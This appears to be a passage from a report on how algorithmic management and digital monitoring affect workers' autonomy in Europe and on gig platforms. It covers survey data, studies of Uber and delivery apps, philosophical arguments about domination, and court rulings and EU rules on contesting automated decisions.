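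*Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, Joint Research Centre, 2025) compares groups of workers. It calls the spread of digital monitoring and algorithmic management into ordinary jobs "platformisation", because these practices first became prominent on platforms, and it distinguishes four of them. Physical monitoring tracks where workers are, through cameras, sensors or GPS. Activity monitoring tracks what they do on digital devices, such as their keystrokes, emails and internet use. Algorithmic direction covers shifts, tasks, instructions and speed, and algorithmic evaluation covers scores and rankings.

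The table compares each group with the 33 per cent of the workforce who use digital tools but face at most one of the four practices. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. They account for country, sector, occupation, age, sex, income, length of service, union representation, firm size and country of birth. The autonomy score combines people's answers about the order, pace and content of their tasks.

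| Group | Practices | Share of workers | Autonomy | Flexible hours | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full platformisation | All four | 2% | −0.30 | −0.17 | +0.18 |
| Physical | Physical monitoring and direction | 7% | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.08 |
| Informational | Activity monitoring and evaluation | 9% | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.10 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Partial | Other combinations | 42% | −0.05 | −0.07 | +0.04 |
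| No digital tools | None | 6% | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.07 |

If autonomy scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.30 would put the average fully platformised worker at about the 38th percentile of the comparison group, and the average physically platformised worker at about the 46th. The gap is noticeable for the roughly three or four million people who face all four practices, and slight for the much larger number who face fewer. Even with every adjustment, the model accounts for only 3.4 per cent of the variation in autonomy.

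Before adjustment, fully platformised workers earned half a standard deviation less than the comparison group. After adjustment, the pay gap was practically zero (0.005), while the autonomy gap had barely moved, from −0.32 to −0.30. Comparing only adjusted wages would therefore have missed the difference in autonomy.

The main null result is for informational platformisation, in which workers' screens are monitored and their performance is ranked. These workers report about as much say over the order, pace and content of their work as the comparison group, and no more stress, but their hours are less flexible. Informational platformisation is most common in finance and professional services, where a firm may check results closely and still let employees choose the method.

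Workers who use no digital tools have less autonomy than the physically platformised, even though no algorithm directs them, and they report less stress than the comparison group. Their jobs resemble what Karasek called passive jobs. Low discretion existed long before software, and removing the software from a job would not necessarily give the worker more discretion.

### Which practices, and where

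Two working papers from 2026 analyse the AIM-WORK data further. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) examine each practice separately and find that those directing how workers carry out tasks, and how fast, are most strongly linked to reduced discretion and more intense work. Algorithmic management overall is also linked to more stress and fewer chances to take a break, though the size and even the direction of the link depend on the practice. Exposure to several practices at once tends to make the outcomes worse. This agrees with the gap between full and physical platformisation in the table, and suggests that an investigator who assesses each tool separately may miss part of the effect.

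*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026) links platformisation to lower autonomy and more intense work almost exclusively in Central and Eastern Europe, while results in Western countries are generally neutral. The paper attributes the difference to labour market institutions, which affect workers' power to refuse or bargain.

The kind of software may also differ between countries. In AIM-WORK, 40 per cent of Polish workers and 35 per cent of Finnish workers said that a system allocates their tasks, and 27 and 28 per cent said that one allocates their shifts. But 18 per cent of Polish workers receive automated instructions and 12 per cent have their speed set automatically, compared with 4 and 2 per cent of Finnish workers. Finnish employers seem to use software to distribute work but let staff decide how to do it. Two countries are too few to generalise about Europe,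 but the comparison shows that workers can have different amounts of discretion even where software allocates tasks and shifts to similar shares of them.

The neutral finding for the West is also an average, so it cannot show that algorithmic management is harmless in, say, a Danish warehouse. *Computer in command* (2024), from the European centre-left think tank FEPS, surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76 per cent were under at least one form of algorithmic management, and they reported less autonomy, a greater workload and more stress. These results do not describe the whole Nordic workforce, because the survey covered only union members in sectors where such software is common.

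Eurofound's report of October 2026 draws on a different survey, which included more than 36,600 interviews in 35 countries, according to Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026). In the report's analysis, which covers only employees, 19 per cent of EU employees said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18 per cent that it allocates their tasks and 10 per cent that it determines their working hours. The last figure is less than half of AIM-WORK's 24 per cent. The wording may explain much of the difference, because AIM-WORK asked whether people get their rosters automatically "via a digital device", and some may have said yes when a manager wrote the rota and an app delivered it.

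The three functions differ in their links with job strain:

- Performance monitoring has one of the strongest links with strain. In jobs that are already strained, it also goes with more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than the strain and the monitoring would separately predict. The extra effect is small.
- Scheduling has an equally prominent link with strain overall. Among employees already in strained jobs, however, it slightly softens the damage, a result that is only marginally significant.
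- Task allocation has the weakest link with strain and neither worsens nor eases its effects. It is the function that most often goes with new tasks, the loss of old ones and more contact with colleagues.

Employees under algorithmic management were also more likely to say that technology sets their pace, which is direct evidence about discretion. The results for job resources, which include autonomy, are more mixed than those for job demands. Eurofound did not separately examine step-by-step instructions, which may reduce workers' discretion the most.

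Eurofound's finding on monitoring seems to contradict the neutral result for informational platformisation, but the two surveys measured different things. Eurofound's category includes any program that tracks performance, whether in a warehouse or a bank, while informational platformisation combines activity monitoring with evaluation, mostly in offices. Monitoring also doesn't take away any decision by itself. A picker who knows her supervisor can see her rate may still be free to pause for a minute, but choose not to. Asking whether she can take breaks would not reveal this, but asking about exhaustion might.

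Finance shows that prevalence alone is a poor guide to the effect on autonomy. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that finance has the highest rates of task allocation (34 per cent) and performance monitoring (35 per cent), compared with 16 and 17 per cent for all workers. But informational platformisation, which has neutral results for autonomy, is also most common in finance. Transport has the highest rate of automated scheduling, at 18 per cent, and in AIM-WORK it combines physical monitoring with algorithmic direction more than any other sector.

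The most favourable survey results concern AI that workers operate themselves. Eurofound found that people who use generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) do fewer monotonous tasks and more often assess the quality of their own work, particularly if they are professionals or managers. Similarly, AI users in AIM-WORK, who mostly use chatbots on their own initiative, reported an average of 0.87 of the eight algorithmic management practices, compared with 1.62 for workers whose only digital tool is a mobile device. Much of the algorithmic direction in Europe therefore reaches workers through a phone or a handheld scanner, and many of these workers have never used a chatbot at work.

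### Cause and selection

Each of these surveys covers a single point in time, so none can show that the software reduced anyone's discretion. Employers may find it easiest to automate the management of jobs that were already tightly controlled. Train drivers, for example, obeyed signals and timetables long before there were computers in the cab. In AIM-WORK, 37 per cent of locomotive drivers said that they must follow automated instructions, against 10 per cent of all workers, although the sample contained only 49 drivers. If drivers report little say over the order and pace of their work, signals and timetables explain more of it than the algorithm does.

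Statistical adjustment removes only part of this problem. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues adjusted for occupation in broad groups, one of which includes train drivers, forklift drivers and factory machine operators. Within such a group, employers may still use the software more in the more regimented jobs. Some managers may also like control for its own sake, and so both buy the software and write strict rules. The bias could also run the other way if the workers who minded most have already left.

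People can say that a system allocates their tasks and still be in control of their work. Eighteen per cent of self-employed people in AIM-WORK said this, almost as high a share as among employees. Some presumably get their tasks from a client's software, but others may have chosen a program to organise their own day.

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues therefore warn against a causal reading. Fernandez Macias (2026) goes further in *Data, algorithms and platforms*, concluding that digitisation has eroded workers' autonomy. The country results make it hard to believe that the software does this on its own, since similar practices would then have similar effects in the West. But the results are compatible with the claim that such software reduces discretion where employers are free to use it that way.

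Experiments can settle questions of cause, but the clearest one available measured the advice and slogans workers produced rather than their discretion. In that experiment, reported in the TUM article, researchers paid about 1,000 online gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. They randomly assigned either an algorithm or a person to guide and evaluate each worker, then invited the workers to advise others on writing good slogans. Workers under the algorithm offered roughly 20 per cent less advice, and their advice was worse, though their slogans were about as good as the other group's.

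The experiment assigned workers to the algorithm at random, so differences in the kind of job or worker can't explain the fall in helpfulness. The slogans were equally good, so a company that checked only its output would have missed the change. But the experiment does not show whether workers under the algorithm had less to decide. To test that, researchers would have to keep the software constant and vary the choices it leaves open, for example by letting a random half of the pickers in a warehouse choose the order in which they collect items.

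In a further study by the same team, participants read about a workplace where a manager either evaluated performance or planned schedules, alone or with the help of an algorithm. The algorithm made people less inclined to help others when the manager used it for evaluation, but not when the manager used it for scheduling. Keeping a human manager in the loop did not prevent the harm from algorithmic evaluation. Participants were reacting to a written scenario, and people might behave differently in a real job.

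Some evidence suggests that AI can also widen discretion. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) review research on software developers and report that AI shifted their time from coordination and project management towards programming, which made their work more autonomous. The changes were clearest in open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and improve. Conventional companies often changed little about how they organised work, even when individuals became more productive. Developers who need fewer meetings can work more independently of their colleagues. In open-source projects, where contributors often pick their own problems, they probably also gain time for work they have chosen, but in a company a manager could fill those hours with assigned tasks.

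## Platform work: free hours, controlled work

A courier who delivers meals through an app has more say over his hours than almost any employee, but he can have very little say over the work itself. This makes it hard to judge how much discretion platform workers have. Companies tend to emphasize the hours, while their critics emphasize everything else. In June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted the first global treaty on platform work, which covers algorithmic management as well as pay, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

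### How an app steers a courier

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) describes how seven American ride, delivery and shopping companies steer the people who work through them. The researchers interviewed 95 workers, read the companies' policies and surveyed 127 workers in Texas. They did the fieldwork between 2020 and 2023, so some of the companies' rules may have changed since.

The company first decides who gets an offer. According to its privacy notice, Uber matches drivers with passengers partly by using past behaviour to predict how likely a driver is to accept. DoorDash, the largest American meal delivery company, also tries to predict which couriers will accept which offers. Shipt, which delivers groceries, sends its most lucrative orders to its highest-rated shoppers. Couriers can't choose orders they never see, and they may not know that those orders went to somebody else.

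When an offer arrives, a worker may see the fee and the destination but not how the company calculated the fee. Before 2021, Shipt paid $5 an order plus 7.5 per cent of the order's value, so a shopper with an $80 order could check that she was due $11. Shipt now bases pay on its own estimate of the time and effort involved, which shoppers cannot check. DoorDash sets its fees partly by an order's "desirability" and declined to explain how it measures this. Of the seven companies, only Amazon Flex pays a flat hourly rate.

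DoorDash couriers may decline offers, but the company records every refusal. It was piloting a programme that gave top priority for the best-paid orders to couriers who had accepted at least 70 per cent of offers, completed 95 per cent of orders, kept a customer rating of 4.7 and made 100 deliveries in the past 30 days. Couriers could also choose to be paid by the hour, but they could then decline only one offer an hour and earned nothing for the time between orders.

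Customer ratings also affect later offers. Shipt averages a shopper's last 50 ratings. After two customers gave a shopper in Michigan four stars out of five, she made less than $150 on a Sunday instead of her usual $200. A shopper in Houston got one star because the store had run out of what the customer wanted, and needed two weeks to recover.

Bonuses even influence when workers stop for the day. Uber offered one driver in San Francisco an extra $150 for completing 50 trips in four days. A driver who had done 49 by the last evening would lose the $150 by going home. Bonuses can also make people accept work that loses money. A DoorDash courier in Oregon, who would get $600 for making 250 deliveries in two months, once drove a 60-mile round trip for $10. At the IRS rate of 56 cents a mile, the trip cost her $33.60. Human Rights Watch found from her records that she averaged $14.04 an hour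 with the bonus, four cents above the local minimum wage, and $8.50 without it.

Finally, the company can suspend or close the account, which platforms call deactivation. Of the 127 Texans, 40 had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of those said the company eventually cleared them. Shipt told one shopper in Austin that more than 10 per cent of her deliveries were late, although her screenshots showed one late delivery in over 60. She took the online course Shipt demanded, but Shipt then deactivated her for not taking it, and she had to repeat it twice before she could work again. The survey can't show how common such errors are, because Human Rights Watch recruited respondents partly through a drivers' association, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. But deactivation can influence people who never experience it. Of the 127 respondents, 65 said they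 were fearful or very fearful of it.

### What free hours are worth

In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, which Human Rights Watch cites, 49 per cent of American platform workers said that control over their schedule was a major reason for doing the work.

*The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) estimated what that control was worth to Uber drivers. It uses the reservation wage, the lowest pay at which someone will work a given hour. If a driver works when she expects $15 an hour but stays home when she could expect $25, her reservation wage must be higher in the second hour. The study traced such choices hour by hour for nearly 200,000 American drivers between September 2015 and April 2016. A driver's surplus, or what she gained by working, is the difference between her earnings and her reservation wage.

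Suppose a mother's reservation wage is $12 an hour while her children are at school and $30 once they are home, and driving always pays $20 an hour. If she chooses her hours, she drives for the four school hours and gains 4 × $8 = $32. If she has to work a six-hour shift that runs two hours past the end of school, she loses 2 × $10 on those hours and gains only $12 overall. An eight-hour shift would leave her $8 worse off than staying at home, so she would turn the job down.

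The economists estimate that drivers gained more than twice as much as they would have under less flexible arrangements. In the 2017 working-paper version, they also estimate that drivers would have cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had been forced to work inflexibly at the same pay. These drivers had all chosen Uber, so they probably valued flexibility more than most people do. An earlier study, which the paper cites, found that applicants for call-centre jobs would on average give up little pay for flexibility. Uber supplied the data and employed one of the four authors, though it had no right to dispute the findings.

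The estimate compares free hours with fixed hours, but not with equally free hours without acceptance targets or hidden fees. It is therefore a good argument against forcing drivers into shifts, but a weak one for the other ways Uber steers them. A company could reply that free hours make some steering necessary, because it must give drivers a reason to work on a wet Friday night. That would justify a higher fare that everyone can see, which is what Uber used at the time. Drivers and passengers both saw the multiplier before the trip, and the driver's pay rose in proportion to the fare. The need to attract drivers doesn't explain why a company would conceal how it sets their pay.

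Free hours also help people who could not work fixed shifts. *Online platform work in the European Union*, by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, surveyed people who do platform work entirely online, such as programming or translation. Of those with no other job, 32 per cent were homemakers with caring responsibilities, 20 per cent were students and 16 per cent were unemployed.

### A voice tool for deaf couriers

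A platform's software can also remove an obstacle from the work itself. In mid-2022 one of China's two main food delivery platforms introduced a tool that makes phone calls for couriers who are deaf or hard of hearing. Many customers live in gated apartment complexes, and a courier who can't phone may be stuck at the entrance, the economists Yanyou Chen and Mitchell Hoffman explained in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026). The courier picks a standard message or writes his own, for instance to ask for the door code. A natural-sounding AI voice then calls the customer, explains that the courier has impaired hearing and passes on the message.

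*Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) compared the performance of these couriers and non-disabled couriers before and after the tool arrived. Before, the deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers earned 10 per cent less per hour, although the platform paid everyone the same per order. They were slower at the customer's door and got over 30 per cent more bad ratings, each of which brought a fine. The tool closed about three-quarters of the gap in speed at the door, two-thirds of the gap in bad ratings and a third of the gap in hourly pay. Couriers with profound hearing loss, who cannot hear even a shout, benefited most. The deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers also worked longer hours and quit less often, which made them more profitable to the platform.

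This is augmentation in the full sense, because the couriers had accepted the aim of delivering the meal and they decide what the voice will say. But the tool did not change who sets the fees or who fines couriers for bad ratings. It helped them meet the platform's standards without giving them any say in those standards. The same deployment can therefore augment a courier at the customer's door and leave him subordinated in other parts of the job. Some of these couriers may not mind that subordination. According to Sixth Tone's *How China's Deaf Delivery Riders Find a New Life in Gig Work* (2026), couriers with hearing disabilities feel that algorithm-dominated work finally treats them fairly.

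### British drivers after Uber changed its pricing

Uber used to pay its British drivers a fixed share, most recently 75 per cent, of a fare based on time and distance. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and had extended it across the country by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors that it only partly discloses. One driver learned from a passenger that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Under the old 75 per cent share, he would have received £48.

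Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined the effects in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. Through it, 258 drivers used their legal right to a copy of their records, which covered more than 1.5 million trips.

Drivers' average pay, adjusted for inflation and before fuel and other costs, fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count all the time drivers were logged on and ready to work. Uber prefers to count only the time they spent carrying passengers or driving to collect them, and on that basis pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. The two sets of figures imply that the share of working time spent on jobs fell from about 60 to about 53 per cent, so most of the loss came from longer unpaid waits. Of the 114 drivers with records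 for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

Uber has said that its share of fares remained stable. The mean did stay at 25 per cent, but the median rose to 29 per cent. Uber took its largest shares, sometimes more than half, from the most expensive trips, while on some others it paid the driver more than the passenger paid.

Pay also became harder to predict. The researchers trained statistical models on more than 60 facts about each trip in one year, then used them to predict pay for the next year's trips. A model trained on 2021 trips explained 84 per cent of the variation in 2022 pay, but one trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average would have. This makes free hours less valuable, because a driver can choose the hours worth working only if she has a fair idea of what they will pay. Drivers may be able to relearn the pattern, since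 a model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well.

The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay or the longer waits. Passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing, and the drivers who volunteered their data may have had more trouble with Uber than most. But the new system directly changed how Uber splits each fare.

Dynamic pricing also lets companies pay drivers differently for the same work. In 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Researchers at Columbia University, whom Human Rights Watch cites, worry that such systems could learn the lowest wage each worker would accept and tailor offers to it. The mother who gained $8 an hour on school mornings would then get offers worth perhaps $13 an hour, and gain only $1 an hour. She would still choose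 her own hours, but the company would take most of what that freedom was worth to her. Human Rights Watch describes this as a risk and does not claim to have found a company doing it.

### Skilled work online

It would be natural to expect more discretion in platform work that needs more skill. The Eurofound survey suggests otherwise. It covered 3,830 online workers in 15 EU countries, most of whom provided skilled professional services. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports that 78 per cent worked under time tracking, 67 per cent under monitoring of their communications and 53 per cent under screen monitoring, such as screenshots or keystroke logs. Eurofound sorted the respondents into four regimes:

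| Regime | Share of respondents | Choice of tasks | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive control | 43% | Restricted | Intensive |
| Gamified assignment | 29% | Restricted | Moderate |
| Freelance surveillance | 14% | Wide | Intensive |
| Low control | 14% | Wide | Minimal |

"Gamified" means the platform uses points and rankings to make workers compete for jobs. Under the first two regimes, which cover 72 per cent of respondents, the platform or the client largely decides who does what. Freelance surveillance is closer to the monitored office work in AIM-WORK, because people choose their tasks but work under close monitoring.

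More than half of the software developers were under comprehensive control, and only 10 per cent were under low control. Eurofound suggests that platforms control professional work by splitting it into small, closely specified tasks. Workers over 50 faced less monitoring, perhaps because an established reputation lets them choose less intrusive platforms.

Eurofound's survey of online platform workers in Europe is evidence that control can be tight even in highly skilled work, and that freedom to choose tasks doesn't always come with freedom from monitoring. Eurofound recruited whoever it could conveniently reach, so the percentages describe the respondents, not the whole workforce, and can't support its conclusion that most of these workers are under extensive surveillance and control.

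### Riders who choose from a list

*Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* comes closer than these studies to isolating the effect of discretion. Kyung, who studies information systems at the National University of Singapore, ran the experiment with one of Asia's largest unions of delivery riders. She recruited members who used the local market's leading app and randomly assigned them to three conditions. In the first, an algorithm gave riders their orders and left them no decision. In the second, riders chose from a list of orders that an AI system recommended. In the third, they worked without algorithmic intervention.

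Riders who chose from the list took longer over deliveries than riders under full algorithmic control, but made more profit for the distance they travelled. They also reported feeling more proficient and autonomous than both those riders and the riders who worked without an algorithm. Removing the software may therefore not be the best way to give riders more discretion. A short list of good options may be easier to choose from than everything on offer.

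The higher profit doesn't necessarily mean higher hourly earnings, because Kyung measured profit by distance and the deliveries took longer. A company that cared only about speed would also have reason to reject the list. All the riders belonged to a union, so they may have valued choice more than other riders do.

### What each refusal costs

The meal courier may decline any order, but whether this makes him free to choose his work depends on what happens after he does.

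Suppose a courier works under a rule like DoorDash's, and his acceptance rate is exactly the 70 per cent he needs to get priority for the best-paid orders. The next order pays £3 and will take half an hour. If he declines it, his rate will fall below 70 per cent and he will lose that priority. If the priority is worth £15 an evening to him, he can't sensibly refuse the £3 job, though nobody has ordered him to take it. On an app with no such rule, he would lose only the £3 and perhaps a few minutes waiting. He is equally free to choose his hours on both apps, but he can really choose his tasks only on the second. Logging off doesn't help, because his acceptance rate will be the same when he comes back.

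Often a driver won't know which kind of app he is using. One of the British drivers described getting no offers for a while and wondering if this was because he had just rejected two. He would then accept the next trip even if it didn't suit him. If enough drivers think like this, a company could get the benefit of a penalty without imposing one. Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose hourly pay held up after dynamic pricing tended to have somewhat higher acceptance rates. Refusing trips may cost drivers money, or drivers with better offers may have less reason to refuse.

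Refusals also give the company information. A courier who turns down every order below £5 reveals the lowest fee he will accept. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026), a study based on interviews with 37 platform managers, examines whether workers unintentionally strengthen the systems they resist. The British case shows another way this could happen. Drivers who suspected Uber was taking too much began asking passengers what they had paid, and Uber banned the question. Resistance can also change the rules in workers' favour. In Colorado, a project that pooled drivers' data to estimate Uber's share of fares influenced a law that requires companies to disclose the fare, distance and direction before a driver accepts a ride.

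The courier can't find out alone how refusing orders affects him, because he sees only his own offers. The company could easily find out by ignoring refusals when it assigns orders to a random group of couriers, then comparing their later offers with everyone else's. If it won't, couriers can pool their records as the British drivers did. An investigator would look for pairs of couriers with similar ratings who were in the same area at the same time, one of whom accepted an order that the other declined. She would compare how long each waited for the next offer once free, what it paid, and whether either received a warning or lost priority. If the couriers who declined did no worse across many pairs, they would have good reason to believe that they can turn down work as freely as they choose when to log on.

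## Contestability: the power to refuse, challenge and leave

A person can contest a system by refusing an order, challenging a decision or leaving. Philosophers have a well-developed argument that the power to do these things is important, even though most people seldom object to anything at work.

### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit revived an idea from ancient Rome in *Republicanism* (1997): to be free is to live under nobody else's power. His argument relies on the case of a slave whose master is kind and always lets him do as he likes. It goes in four steps:

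1. On a common view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices.
2. The kindly master never interferes, so on this view his slave is free.
3. But the slave is not free. The master could start interfering tomorrow, out of boredom or bad temper, and the slave could do nothing about it.
4. Freedom therefore requires more than the absence of interference. It requires that nobody has the power to interfere at will.

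Pettit calls exposure to someone else's power to interfere at will "domination", and freedom from it "non-domination". Someone can interfere at will if nothing forces them to take account of the interests and opinions of the person affected. People can also interfere without dominating. When Ulysses' sailors kept him tied to the mast, they were carrying out his own decision, because he had ordered them to tie him there and ignore his pleas.

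Critics mostly attack the third step. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that interference can explain what is wrong with the slave's position. Real masters are likely to interfere sooner or later, and a slave who has to please his master can't both speak his mind and be left alone. If a master were certain never to interfere, whatever the slave did, they think the slave would lose no freedom. Pettit replies that, on this view, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master, which doesn't seem like the right way to become free.

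Thomas Simpson raises a different objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Enough people acting together could overpower anyone, so if the mere possibility of interference takes away freedom, nobody has ever been free. This is a serious objection to non-domination as an all-or-nothing ideal, but a much weaker one to a test that measures degrees of domination. To interfere with you, your neighbours would have to conspire and then evade the police, while a master only has to change his mind.

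### The sensible headset

Suppose the warehouse picker's headset gives her only sensible instructions. It sends her by the shortest route, spaces out the heavy boxes and leaves her time to drink water. In two years she has never wanted to refuse an instruction. But the company can raise the target rate overnight without asking anyone, and it can dismiss a picker who falls behind. On Pettit's account, the company dominates her now, even if it never raises the rate.

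A second warehouse has the same headsets, routes and targets. But here a picker may skip an instruction if she gives a reason, the company can change the target only if an elected committee agrees, and a panel that includes workers can cancel a warning. A visitor on a normal day would notice no difference, because pickers in both warehouses have the same limited discretion and move the same number of boxes. The difference would appear when a picker hurt her back or the company wanted faster work. To find it earlier, the visitor would have to read the rules and ask how past disputes had ended.

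People often have to ask a favour to contest a system's decision. According to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), warehouse workers who get an unfair result from the software can't simply put it down to an error. They must make "an entreaty to their manager", and much depends on how managers handle discrepancies in the data. If a picker's scanner fails for ten minutes, she may need her manager to record a fault instead of idleness. Even if he always does so because he likes her, she still depends on his goodwill.

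Writers disagree about whether software reduces or worsens this kind of dependence. In *Rule by Automation* (2022), Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that governments can free citizens from the whims of officials by automating decisions. Something similar may be true in a warehouse, where a foreman with a grudge can't send a picker to the heaviest aisle if a program assigns the aisles. But in *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy* (2022), which looks at ride-hailing and food delivery, James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad argue that algorithms can sustain a system in which a company's owners and managers dominate its workers.

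Both could be right, because a program can take arbitrary power away from the foreman but leave it with whoever is allowed to rewrite the program. Automation protects the picker only to the extent that the company also has to follow the rules.

### Government at work

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies a similar idea to ordinary jobs in *Private Government* (2017). In her account, a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, so firms have governments just as states do. A government is private when the people under it have no standing to ask how it is run, and she thinks this is true of most American workplaces. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Her examples include poultry plants that refused workers toilet breaks and employers who punish staff for what they say or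 do in their free time.

Non-domination is compatible with orders as long as the person who gives them has limits and has to answer for them. A ship's crew obeys the captain in a storm without debate, but an inquiry can question the captain afterwards. Anderson's critics can answer that every job involves taking orders. A hospital can't list in advance everything a porter will need to do in a year, so it hires him to follow reasonable instructions as they come up. The economist Ronald Coase explained the existence of firms in roughly this way in 1937. Anderson accepts that this explains why somebody must be in charge, but it doesn't explain why that person should be able to punish a porter for his politics, or why the porter should have no appeal.

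A harder objection is that workers can quit, as slaves could not. The economist Tyler Cowen makes this case in a reply printed in Anderson's book, arguing that employers who compete for staff would lose too much by treating them badly. How well the right to quit protects workers depends on what quitting costs each side. Say the picker earns $720 a week and would need five weeks to find a similar job. Quitting would cost her $3,600. The company would lose perhaps $300 of work, since her replacement would reach full speed within days. She would put up with any change that was less bad for her than losing $3,600, and the company would spend no more than $300 to keep her. Her right to quit therefore only weakly limits what the company can do.

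In *Exit Left* (2017), the political theorist Robert Taylor argues that governments should fight domination by making it easier to leave, through more competition and more help for people who move. A warehouse picker who had savings and could start next door on Monday would have little to fear from her current employer. This is a good remedy where employers differ, but it does less for her if every warehouse in the area uses the same headset and targets.

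Being able to quit also protects people least in the jobs they would most hate to lose, such as those that pay well above what they could earn elsewhere. A right to challenge decisions avoids this problem because workers can use it and keep their jobs.

### Subordination as a legal test

Courts were deciding which workers were subordinate long before companies managed workers by app, because many labour rights belong only to people who work under another's direction. The legal meaning of "subordinate" is broad enough to include an employee with a strong union and an excellent appeals procedure, if her employer may tell her what to do.

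In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), two London drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, led a claim for the minimum wage and paid holiday. Uber's contracts presented it as a booking agent for independent drivers. The UK Supreme Court looked past the contracts to the way the work was done and emphasised five facts:

- Uber set the fares, and drivers could not charge more.
- Uber wrote the contract, and drivers had no say in its terms.
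- Uber limited drivers' freedom to refuse trips. It withheld the destination until the driver had collected the passenger, tracked how many requests he accepted, and after warnings logged him off for ten minutes if he refused too many.
- Uber controlled how drivers did the job. It vetted their cars, the app gave them a route, and poor ratings could cost them their accounts.
- Uber kept contact between driver and passenger to a minimum, so that a driver could not build up customers of his own.

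The court concluded that drivers were in "a position of subordination and dependency" and could in practice earn more only by working longer. Their freedom to choose their hours did not affect the terms on which they worked once they had logged on. The third fact concerns the power to refuse, and the fifth affects the power to leave, because a driver who leaves Uber takes no customers with him.

In 2023, the same court reached the opposite result in a case about Deliveroo. It held that the company's riders were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of trade union rights, chiefly because they could send almost anyone to do a delivery in their place. They could also reject orders and ride for competitors. The court was right to count a real power to refuse as evidence against subordination. But the riders' union also failed to secure the right to bargain collectively with Deliveroo,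 and people who can turn down any single order may still need a union to change the fee for all of them.

France's highest civil court ruled on Uber in March 2020, a year before the British one. French law calls a worker subordinate if the employer has the power to give orders, check that the worker carries them out and punish failures. The court found that Uber had all three powers and called the driver's self-employed status fictitious. He had joined a service that Uber organised, had no customers of his own and did not set his prices. Uber could cut his pay for taking an inefficient route and temporarily disconnect him after he refused three rides.

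The two courts relied on much the same facts but gave drivers different rights. Britain has a middle category of "workers", who get the minimum wage and holiday pay but no protection against unfair dismissal. France has only employees and the self-employed, so the French driver counted as an employee with full rights.

Winning in court did not give British drivers a say in how Uber ran the service. In March 2021 Uber began to guarantee them the minimum wage, but only from the moment they accepted a trip. The Supreme Court had held that time spent logged on and ready to work also counted. When Uber introduced dynamic pricing two years later, drivers had to accept the new terms or leave.

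### The European presumption of employment

Lawsuits like these take years, and each driver has to prove the facts against a company that holds most of the evidence. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to shift that burden. It covers companies that organise paid work through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes that this extends beyond delivery and taxi apps to businesses such as online marketplaces for freelancers.

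The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) describes how the presumption works. If the facts indicate "direction and control", the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform must then prove otherwise. How the work is done in practice matters more than the wording of the contract, and the relevant facts include automated monitoring and decision-making. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date. Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025) notes that the presumption doesn't automatically extend to tax, criminal or social security cases.

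Governments tried to agree on EU-wide criteria, failed, and left the details to each country. The same courier could therefore count as an employee in one member state and as self-employed in another.

### What a person can contest

Becoming an employee gives the courier a minimum wage but not an explanation of why his account was closed. Three European laws deal more directly with challenges to automated decisions.

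| Law | Who can use it | What they can demand | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms, including many self-employed people | An explanation, then a human review with a written reply | Does not cover conventional workplaces |
| AI Act | People affected by high-risk AI, which includes many systems for managing staff | Notice that the system is in use, and an explanation of its role in a serious decision | No general right to have the decision changed |
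| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Human intervention, and a chance to state their case and contest the decision | Does not apply if a human played a real part |

The Directive goes furthest. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. A worker can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects him, and then for a review. The platform must reply within two weeks. If it finds that the decision violated his rights, it must correct the decision within another two weeks or, where that is impossible, compensate him. Member states must also protect people from retaliation for using these rights, which would otherwise be of little use to a courier who feared losing his best orders if he complained.

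Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) lists several things platforms may not do with workers' data, such as tracking people who are off duty or predicting whether they will join a union. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing an automated system or substantially changing one, which gives workers a chance to object before the new system or change hurts anyone.

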